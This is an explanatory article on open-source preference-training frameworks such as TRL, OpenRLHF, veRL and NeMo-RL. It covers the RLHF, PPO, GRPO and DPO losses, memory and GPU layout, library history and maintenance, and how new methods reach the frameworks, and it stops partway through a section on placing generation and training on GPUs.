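# Open-source frameworks for RLHF and preference training

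## What a preference-training framework does

A preference-training framework is a software library that adjusts a language model's weights so that its answers score better when judged by people, another model or a checking program. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from large amounts of text. Preference training is part of the next stage, called post-training. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Outside the large laboratories, people mostly run RLHF with open-source libraries: TRL from Hugging Face, OpenRLHF, veRL, which began at ByteDance, and NeMo-RL from NVIDIA.

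### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

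Preference training uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. A preference dataset is a list of such triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred completion and a rejected one.

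The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number. For each triple its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred completion, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. If the preferred completion scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; with the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted its reward model's scores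 so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Even with this simple loss, OpenAI's reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset. Labelers had ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and keeping each prompt's pairs together in the batch fixed the problem. The labels are also noisy, as the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

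For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest form of this verifiable reward, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. Unit tests can provide the reward for code. The rest of the training loop doesn't have to change. In NeMo-RL, an "environment" object returns the reward and may contain a math checker, a code runner or a reward model, according to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

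### One PPO step

Proximal policy optimization, PPO, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. It needs four models. The policy is the language model in training, and the reference model is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished completions. The critic estimates at every token how much reward is still to come, and it trains alongside the policy. A step runs roughly as follows, in the order that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on RLHF, sets out:

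1. The framework draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a completion for each.
2. The reward model gives each completion one score.
3. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token in the completion. The difference, times a coefficient $\beta$, becomes a penalty at that token, which keeps the policy from drifting too far. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The framework adds the reward model's score at the last token only.
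4. The critic predicts the reward to come at each token. From these predictions and the actual rewards the framework computes an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected.
5. The trainer computes the policy's token probabilities afresh and updates the weights of policy and critic. It may go over the same batch several times.
6. The next batch of completions comes from the updated policy.

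The policy's part of step 5 maximizes the clipped objective of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ is the policy's weights, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt and all tokens before $a_t$. $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the completion. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since then. $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often 0.2. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

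If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it and it turned out well, raising its probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant and the gradient is zero. For a token that turned out badly, with the same starting probability, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. If an update has lowered a good token's probability to 0.07, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the probability.

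Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$; values of 0.1 and 0.3 both scored somewhat lower. The policy network had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so these tests don't show that the familiar 0.2 is the best setting for a model with billions of weights. Clipping matters only when the trainer makes more than one update per batch because, as Lambert notes, the old and current policies are identical on the first update and every ratio is exactly 1.

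### GRPO and DPO

Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, does away with the critic. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and gave two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because the reward model scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$:

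$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{S}$$

$\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of completion $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token of the completion receives the same advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (PyTorch's standard-deviation function divides by $G-1$ by default, which makes these 1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient.

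The advantage then enters PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO for language models includes it in the reward. Libraries differ in how they average the per-token losses.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 questions, with 64 completions for each. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether training with a critic would have done better. The run made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. DeepSeek used GRPO again for a later and larger model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The original experiment used a trained reward model, although people now associate GRPO with verifiable rewards;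 the choice of reward is independent of the choice of loss.

Direct preference optimization, DPO, goes further and removes the reward model, the critic and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that PPO-based RLHF pursues, a high reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form: it is the reference model with each completion's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between policy and reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with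 the policy itself in place of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $h(y)$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for completion $y$ to the reference model's. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. The other symbols are as before. At the first step, the two models assign the same probabilities, so $h$ is zero for both completions and any correct implementation should give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3 has a loss of 0.47.

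DPO reads its completions from a file, so it needs no text generation during training. Whether this lowers quality seems to depend on the task. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, at summarization and at single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath* describes a related test in mathematics, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers from either the starting model or the current policy. The two sources worked about equally well early in training, but later the current policy's answers were clearly better, because by then the two models wrote differently. The test used plain fine-tuning, so it bears on DPO only indirectly, but it is a reason to generate completions during training.

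### What it costs in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. The standard count comes from *ZeRO* (2019), the paper behind Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. It assumes mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the computation and 32-bit numbers where accuracy matters. It also assumes the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running statistics for every weight. Each parameter then needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two statistics. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same count. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes per parameter for its weights.

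At 7 billion parameters that makes 112 GB for a trained model and 14 GB for a frozen one. If all the models in a run have this size, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Generates text during training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | reward model | none | no | 112 GB |
| PPO | policy, critic | reference model, reward model | yes | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference model, reward model | yes | 140 GB |
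| GRPO with a verifiable reward | policy | reference model | yes | 126 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | no | 126 GB |

The models are usually the same size, but they do not have to be. OpenAI used only 6-billion-parameter reward models for InstructGPT, partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. GRPO can also omit the reference model when it is run without a KL penalty. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes all other weights, greatly reduces the total memory needed.

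Actual memory use is higher than the table shows, because the table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps to compute gradients. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each, *ZeRO* puts them at about 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the trainer discards most of them and recomputes them when needed. Generation also needs working memory, and often its own copy of the policy's weights. An A100, for years the standard GPU for this work, has at most 80 GB of memory. A full PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least four A100s before it processes any tokens.

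### Trainer, rollout engine and orchestration

The trainer, the component that computes gradients and updates weights, also spreads the model over several GPUs. Most frameworks build it on DeepSpeed, PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron. DeepSpeed gives each GPU a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer statistics, and fetches the missing slices when a layer needs them. According to the ZeRO paper, a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 GB on one GPU, but only 30 GB on each of four or 1.9 GB on each of 64, with 1.5 times as much communication.

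Trainers are inefficient at generating text because they are designed to process a finished completion in one pass, whereas generation needs a pass for every new token. Frameworks therefore generate text with a rollout engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, which people also use to serve models to customers. After each update, the framework has to copy the new weights from the trainer to the rollout engine. DPO doesn't need a rollout engine, which is much of the reason people use it.

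The orchestration layer connects the two. It starts the processes, passes prompts, completions and rewards between them, and controls when the weights move. In TRL this can be an ordinary Python script on one GPU. OpenRLHF, veRL and NeMo-RL use Ray, a library that runs Python processes across many machines. NeMo-RL runs one process on each GPU behind a single policy object, so the user's code can treat them all like one GPU. A comparison table in Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (March 2026) rates the infrastructure burden of TRL as low, OpenRLHF as high and veRL as very high. The reasons given, Ray for OpenRLHF and Ray plus a rollout engine for veRL, are factual, but the ratings are the judgment of TRL's maintainer about competing frameworks.

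A launch script in *OpenRLHF* (2024) uses these layers to run PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 A100s. The policy and the reference model share four GPUs, the critic and the reward model share another four, and four vLLM engines use two GPUs each. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy's training state takes 1,120 GB, but four A100s hold at most 320 GB, so a run with this layout has to keep much of that state in CPU memory. Setting this up by hand for every experiment would take a lot of work.

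A framework also handles bookkeeping. For every token of every completion, a PPO run stores the old log-probability, the reference model's log-probability and the critic's prediction, along with a mask that separates the completion from the prompt and padding. Lambert considers bookkeeping mistakes harder to find than errors in the mathematics, because the run does not crash. If the code puts the reward on a padding position instead of the last generated token, or reuses the stored log-probabilities as the current ones so that the ratio between them is always 1, training continues but the model learns the wrong thing.

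## How the libraries developed and who maintains them

TRL's code goes back more than six years, and the other main libraries have all appeared since 2023. Developers built each library around the method people were using at the time, which was first PPO, then DPO, then GRPO with verifiable rewards. Each change of method made parts of the older libraries unnecessary and required parts they didn't have.

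### From PPO to verifiable rewards

TRL, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, began as research code for PPO. *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) dates TRL's first release to January 2023, nearly three years after the first commit (saved code change). By then, other groups were writing libraries to run the InstructGPT recipe on larger models. CarperAI's trlX started as a fork (a separately developed copy) of TRL. In 2023, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat and HPC-AI Tech released ColossalChat. All three seem to have lost prominence since, as none is among the ten libraries that Griggs and Moritz chose to compare in 2025, partly for their recent activity.

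OpenRLHF came out in the summer of 2023 and is still in use. On its package page, the developers thank ColossalChat and DeepSpeed-Chat, whose code design they consulted early on. They say that 80% of RLHF time goes into generating text, so they used vLLM for generation and Ray to place PPO's models on different GPUs. They describe OpenRLHF as the first RLHF framework to combine Ray and vLLM.

DPO made much of this machinery optional. TRL's maintainers added DPO and many related methods, such as KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The newer libraries support far fewer of these methods. According to the comparison Hugging Face published with TRL v1.0, OpenRLHF offers only DPO, and veRL, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL offer none of them. NeMo-RL, however, has supported DPO since its first year.

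ByteDance released veRL in November 2024, designed mainly for speed on large clusters. GRPO became the dominant method soon afterwards. DeepSeek had published it on 5 February 2024, but when Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched the commit histories of seven frameworks, the first GRPO implementation was dated 20 January 2025, 350 days later. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it had trained with GRPO, on the same day. RLOO, a similar method that compares each completion with the average of the others for the same prompt, had taken only 90 days to go from paper to implementation.

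With GRPO, libraries needed fast text generation again, and many new libraries followed in 2025, mostly from companies that train their own models. The first releases and earlier star counts in the table come from Griggs and Moritz, and the later star counts come from Pan. Users of GitHub, the site where these projects keep their code, can bookmark a project by giving it a star.

| Library | First release | Maintainer | Stars, September 2025 | Stars, October 2026 |
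|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | January 2023 | Hugging Face | 15,300 | 19,551 |
| OpenRLHF | July 2023 (August by its own account) | no company | 7,800 | 10,097 |
| veRL | November 2024 | ByteDance | 12,900 | 23,926 |
| AReaL | February 2025 | Ant Group | 2,500 | 5,843 |
| NeMo-RL | March 2025 | NVIDIA | 800 | 2,074 |
| ROLL | May 2025 | Alibaba | 1,900 | 3,430 |
| SkyRL | June 2025 | UC Berkeley | 800 | 2,434 |
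| slime | June 2025 | Tsinghua University and Z.ai | 1,500 | 8,686 |

NeMo-RL replaced an older NVIDIA library, NeMo-Aligner, with which NVIDIA had trained Llama-Nemotron, a model with 253 billion parameters. AReaL's developers concentrated on letting generation and training run at the same time. The developers of slime chose one rollout engine, SGLang, and one trainer, Megatron, because both are fast with large mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba designed ROLL to be configurable for very different users. SkyRL is mainly for agents, models that take many steps with tools before they earn a reward. TRL had no general support for such tasks in 2025, so another group built a library called Verifiers on top of it to add them. (Griggs and Moritz wrote their comparison for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, while developing an RL library of their own, so their remarks on the character of each library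 come from interested parties.)

By March 2026, Hugging Face had surveyed 16 libraries that run generation and training simultaneously in *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), including Prime Intellect's PRIME-RL, ServiceNow's PipelineRL and the Allen Institute for AI's open-instruct. TRL was not among them, and Hugging Face carried out the survey to plan its own version of this design.

### TRL v1.0

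Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL's trainers. If TRL's maintainers renamed an argument or changed a default, those tools could break immediately. Hugging Face accepted responsibility for this with v1.0, released on 31 March 2026, and divided the package into stable and experimental code.

The stable code follows semantic versioning, a convention under which only a new major version, such as 2.0, may break programs that worked before. At v1.0 it covered supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO, but not PPO, the method for which TRL was first written. Anything in the experimental code may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face reasons that researchers publish methods faster than anyone can establish which will last. Leaving new methods out would make TRL irrelevant within months, but promising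 to support all of them would constantly break the projects that depend on it. Maintainers move a method into the stable code when enough people use it to justify maintaining it.

According to the package page for version 1.11 of Hugging Face's *TRL*, the maintainers have since removed three experimental trainers (GFPO, DPPO and PAPO) and promoted one for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The page also lists KTO among the main trainers, although it was still a candidate for promotion in March.

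TRL's maintainers deliberately copy code between trainers instead of sharing it. The DPO and KTO trainers do not inherit from a common "offline trainer" class, and large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are the same almost line for line. The maintainers do this because new training methods can make a shared class obsolete. PPO needed a reward model, DPO did not, and GRPO brought it back as a program that checks answers, so a general class designed around the reward model's original form would have become obsolete twice. Hugging Face admits to a mistake of this kind, a "Judge" class that was meant to unify the ways of evaluating a model's output but that hardly anyone used. With copied code, a correction to one trainer may have to be repeated in several others. Hugging Face calls this manageable, though it gives no figures on bugs or maintenance time.

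### What the adoption figures measure

Hugging Face's announcement of TRL v1.0 reports 3.0 million downloads of the library a month from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, compared with 101,600 for veRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. veRL has the most GitHub stars, with 20,200, followed by TRL with 17,800 and OpenRLHF with 9,200. These are Hugging Face's own comparisons of its library with competitors, and it concludes from them that TRL "operates at a distinctly different scale".

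The download figures are weak support for that. PyPI counts a download each time a machine fetches the package, including automated test systems, which may fetch it many times a day. Installing Unsloth or Axolotl also installs TRL, whether or not the user trains with it. PyPI also misses people who copy a project's code straight from GitHub, which is common with research software, and the comparison has no download figures for PRIME-RL or PipelineRL. Meta's torchtune had 370,900 downloads a month, more than three times as many as veRL, although its last release was 11 months old. LLaMA-Factory, a general fine-tuning tool, had 69,000 stars but only 25,600 downloads. Hugging Face says that the full use of TRL is hard to measure because most of it happens in private. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that much other software depends on TRL.

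### Which new methods reach the frameworks

Most users choose among the methods their framework already contains, so its maintainers strongly influence which methods people try. Pan, at the University of Melbourne, measured how often frameworks add new methods. Pan started with 139,135 papers posted in three computer-science categories between January 2025 and June 2026, and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general training method rather than one for a single task or domain.

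Pan then traced the code of TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL, NeMo-RL, AReaL, ROLL and slime. A method counted as included if an implementation reached the main branch, the shared version of the code from which releases come, whether as a standard feature, an experimental feature or an example script. Even so, only 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3%) were in any of the seven frameworks, and only seven were in three or more. Adding the four other frameworks that met Pan's selection criteria would have raised the rate to 2.4%.

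Methods that make it into a framework usually do so quickly, with a median of 30 days from paper to code. TRL added GSPO, a method from the Qwen team at Alibaba, three days after the paper appeared, and all seven frameworks now have it. In the same month, 43 other papers proposed general methods, and two of those methods made it into a framework.

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of methods that frameworks include. For each of five quarters, Pan counted the papers whose method reached a framework within 180 days. The count was always between 5 and 7, while the number of papers rose from 72 to 386, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. When methods are counted by the date the code arrived instead of the date of the paper, the number rose from 3 in the first quarter of 2025 to 10 in the fourth, so the steady count doesn't mean that maintainers can only absorb about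 six methods a quarter.

To see what distinguished the successful papers, Pan compared the 31 included ones from 2025 with 150 others from the same quarters, chosen at random:

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
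| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Addressed a training failure that someone had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Linked to its training code | 44% | 44% |

Publishing code made no visible difference. The gap in model size can't be due only to companies with many GPUs adding their own methods to their own frameworks. When Pan left out every paper from a company that maintains one of the seven frameworks, large models still appeared in 6 of 19 included papers and only 9 of 119 others. These numbers are small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a large experiment from that of a well-known team or a better method.

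Maintainers rejected very few methods outright. Pan searched 26,960 public discussions and proposed code changes for links to the methods' papers or the papers' exact titles, and found nothing for 1,500 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. People had proposed only 40 of the 1,561. For 25 of those, somebody had written the code and opened a pull request (a request to merge it into the project), and for the other 15, somebody had only asked for the method. Across all seven projects, maintainers declined 8 of the 48 proposals and sent 4 elsewhere, for example to a separate repository.

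More often, maintainers did not reply. Of the 28 pull requests, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had ever merged code into the project. Automatic clean-ups of inactive threads closed 8 of the 20 written requests. However, some maintainers may have considered a method and decided against it in chat groups or inside companies, where conversations leave no public record.

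A merged pull request doesn't prove that a method works. Contributors showed training results in only 26 of the 88 merged pull requests that added a method, about the same proportion as in the unmerged ones. Reviewers mostly commented on design, tests and documentation, and maintainers merged 41 of the 88 with at least one concern unresolved.

Of the 37 methods, only DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO from ByteDance, supplied a setting that any framework now uses by default in every ordinary run. TRL's maintainers adopted DAPO's way of averaging the loss over tokens in August 2025. They also set the KL penalty to zero by default, as DAPO does. Some other corrections switch on only with a related feature. For example, NeMo-RL now corrects the gradient of the KL penalty in every run that uses that penalty. An NVIDIA developer implemented this correction in June 2025 and then withdrew it because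 experiments showed no gain, but it came back a year later as part of a bug fix.

Pan also searched the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters for the 13 recent methods that three or more frameworks include. The developers of six models reported using at least one of these methods. Three reports describe variants under other names, and two are the original publications of a method. The reports for DeepSeek-R1, Llama-Nemotron, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss mention none of the methods, although the first two reports predate most of the methods and OpenAI gave no details for gpt-oss. Averaging the loss over tokens was the most common choice, with three reports.

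Only four of the developers' reports name one of the seven frameworks. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 with slime, Ant Group trained Ring-1T and its successor with AReaL, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with NeMo-RL. Each company maintains or helped create the framework it used. None of the reports mentions using TRL, veRL or OpenRLHF, the three frameworks with the most stars. The sample excludes several large models, including Qwen3, because their abstracts do not mention reinforcement learning, so large models outside the sample may have used these three. Still, the sample suggests that stars are a poor guide to which frameworks developers use to train the largest open models.

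Pan measured only whether code exists, not how many people use it or whether the methods improve anything. The 2.3% rate would not be a concern if most of the other methods were no better than what the frameworks already had. Users can also implement some methods themselves, particularly those that change the reward or the choice of prompts. The classification relied on titles and abstracts, but many of the 70 model reports that Pan read in full had a new method only in the body. Counting all such cases would lower the rate to about 2.1%.

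### Who maintains them and who merges

Companies fund most of these libraries, but who writes the code varies. Pan checked whether the person who opened each successful pull request had merged code into that project before, as a rough test of whether they were a maintainer. ROLL is missing from the table because Alibaba publishes its code in large batches, without public pull requests.

| Framework | Successful pull requests opened by an established merger | Proposals for methods not included | Still open | Declined or redirected | Closed as inactive |
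|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 13 of 23 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| AReaL | 3 of 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeMo-RL | 2 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| slime | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenRLHF | 4 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

veRL takes nearly all its new methods from outside its core team, often as self-contained recipes, and its maintainers did not refuse a single proposal in Pan's sample. They left most of them unanswered or let them expire. TRL's maintainers write more of the code themselves and are much more likely to say no. They ask for tests, documentation and signs that users want the method, which they judge partly by the number of requests. That is a weak signal, because the most requested method in Pan's data drew only eight requests across all seven frameworks in 21 months. NeMo-RL's reviewers asked for training results in 8 of 13 successful pull requests,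 and slime's maintainers accept only changes that they can check in routine runs.

These libraries add new algorithms quickly by the standards of older software. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, normally consider an algorithm only if it was published at least three years ago and has at least 200 citations.

OpenRLHF is the only one of Pan's seven frameworks without a company behind it. Its developers invite volunteers to join by email and collect donations through Open Collective, a site for funding shared projects. They list ByteDance and Alibaba among the library's users, although both maintain competing frameworks. In September 2025 it had 79 contributors, compared with 391 for TRL and 351 for veRL. By mid-October 2026, nobody had changed its main branch for a month, which is too short a time to call the project abandoned. The developers added a new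 training method, FlashREINFORCE, in September 2026 and are promoting a new backend, Molt, for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Moving a project's code out of a company's GitHub account doesn't necessarily make it independent. AReaL moved from Ant Group's account to its own between March and October 2026. The veRL project also has its own account, but Pan still counts ByteDance as its maintainer.

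### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA, which maintains NeMo-RL, will also own the company that maintains TRL. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department has begun asking how it would affect competition, including whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face's position in distributing AI models to harm rivals (summarized in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

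Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds and will not require NVIDIA hardware. Critics replied that NVIDIA could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). The sale to NVIDIA is a change of course for Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. He had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026).

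Huang's promises cover the site where people share models and data, but not whether NVIDIA would keep paying for two overlapping training libraries. Hugging Face's staff will join NVIDIA and keep working on the platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, but neither that article nor Stan's mentions TRL or NeMo-RL. There is a case for keeping both, since TRL is for people who want to start on one GPU and NeMo-RL is for those with a cluster. If NVIDIA stopped developing TRL, its Apache 2.0 licence would let others continue the code, but they would need people to maintain it. A loss of support for Hugging Face's libraries would affect many people who don't use TRL directly, because Unsloth and Axolotl depend on TRL, and OpenRLHF loads its models with Transformers, another Hugging Face library.

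## How generation and training share GPUs

Generation is the slowest part of most reinforcement-learning runs because, unlike training, it needs a separate pass through the model for every new token. In each pass, the GPU reads all the model's weights from its memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 14 GB. An NVIDIA H100 can read about 3.3 TB per second, so a single completion can't grow faster than about 240 tokens per second. Rollout engines therefore generate many completions at once, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every completion.

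*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that generation was only about 20% of the computation in its PPO runs, but with a 1.3-billion-parameter model it took most of the time. Generation's share of the time varies a lot. The 2025 version of *OpenRLHF* puts it at often over 90%, while *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% for a 14-billion-parameter model that veRL trained with completions of up to 16,000 tokens. It was between 47% and 61% in the timings that OpenRLHF's developers published in 2024. Much of the difference probably comes from length, since a chat answer may have a few hundred tokens and a reasoning model's answer may have tens of thousands.

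Hugging Face calculates the generation time for a typical GRPO batch of 512 completions, 8 for each of 64 prompts. On one H100, vLLM generates about 6,300 tokens per second across all completions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,200 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

| Tokens per completion | Tokens in the batch | Time with 7B model | Time with 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 million | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
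| 32,000 | 16 million | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

If speed grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, eight H100s would cut the longest of these times to about 28 minutes. Generation alone would still take almost ten days for a run of 500 such batches.

The example assumes that all completions have the same length, but in practice one prompt may produce completions of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A synchronous framework finishes generating a batch before it starts training on it, so it has to wait for the longest completion. In the veRL run that *RollPacker* describes, GPU utilization peaked near 80% and fell to zero on GPUs whose completions had finished. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that a synchronous framework running generation and training on the same GPUs reaches only 57–83% of the best possible throughput, depending on the workload.

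### Dividing a model among GPUs

Trainers split large models across GPUs in two main ways. DeepSpeed's ZeRO and PyTorch's FSDP split only the storage, and each GPU fetches the missing slices as it needs them. Megatron also splits the computation. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several GPUs, which each compute a part and combine the results. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. Both can be combined with data parallelism, in which several copies of the model process different completions.

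Generation works best when the model is divided differently. Fetching every layer for each new token would be far too slow, so rollout engines use tensor parallelism. They use as little of it as memory allows, because combining partial results takes time. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a veRL run in which 32 training GPUs held two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, each split into two pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Another 40 GPUs generated text with five copies, each spread over eight GPUs. Moving weights from one arrangement to the other is called resharding.

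Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models make the choice of trainer more important. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but under plain ZeRO or FSDP, each GPU has to fetch all the experts, about 1.3 TB of weights per pass. Megatron offers expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its own GPU and sends the tokens there. Small MoE models can do without it, and OpenRLHF's developers listed PPO for MoE models as a feature of their DeepSpeed-based library in 2024. Developers tend to choose Megatron for large MoE models. NVIDIA used it with NeMo-RL to train the MoE model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and slime supports only Megatron.

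Griggs and Moritz consider FSDP among the simpler options and Megatron the fastest at large scale. DeepSpeed is better at moving weights and optimizer statistics out of GPU memory. Megatron is fast but less convenient. Users of slime have to convert Hugging Face weights to Megatron's format, as jhinpan explains in *NeMo-RL vs Slime*, and a new model architecture can require extensive changes to Megatron's code. veRL and NeMo-RL each offer a PyTorch trainer as well as Megatron.

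### DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner

A framework can place the trainer and the rollout engine on the same GPUs, where they take turns (colocated), or give each its own GPUs (disaggregated).

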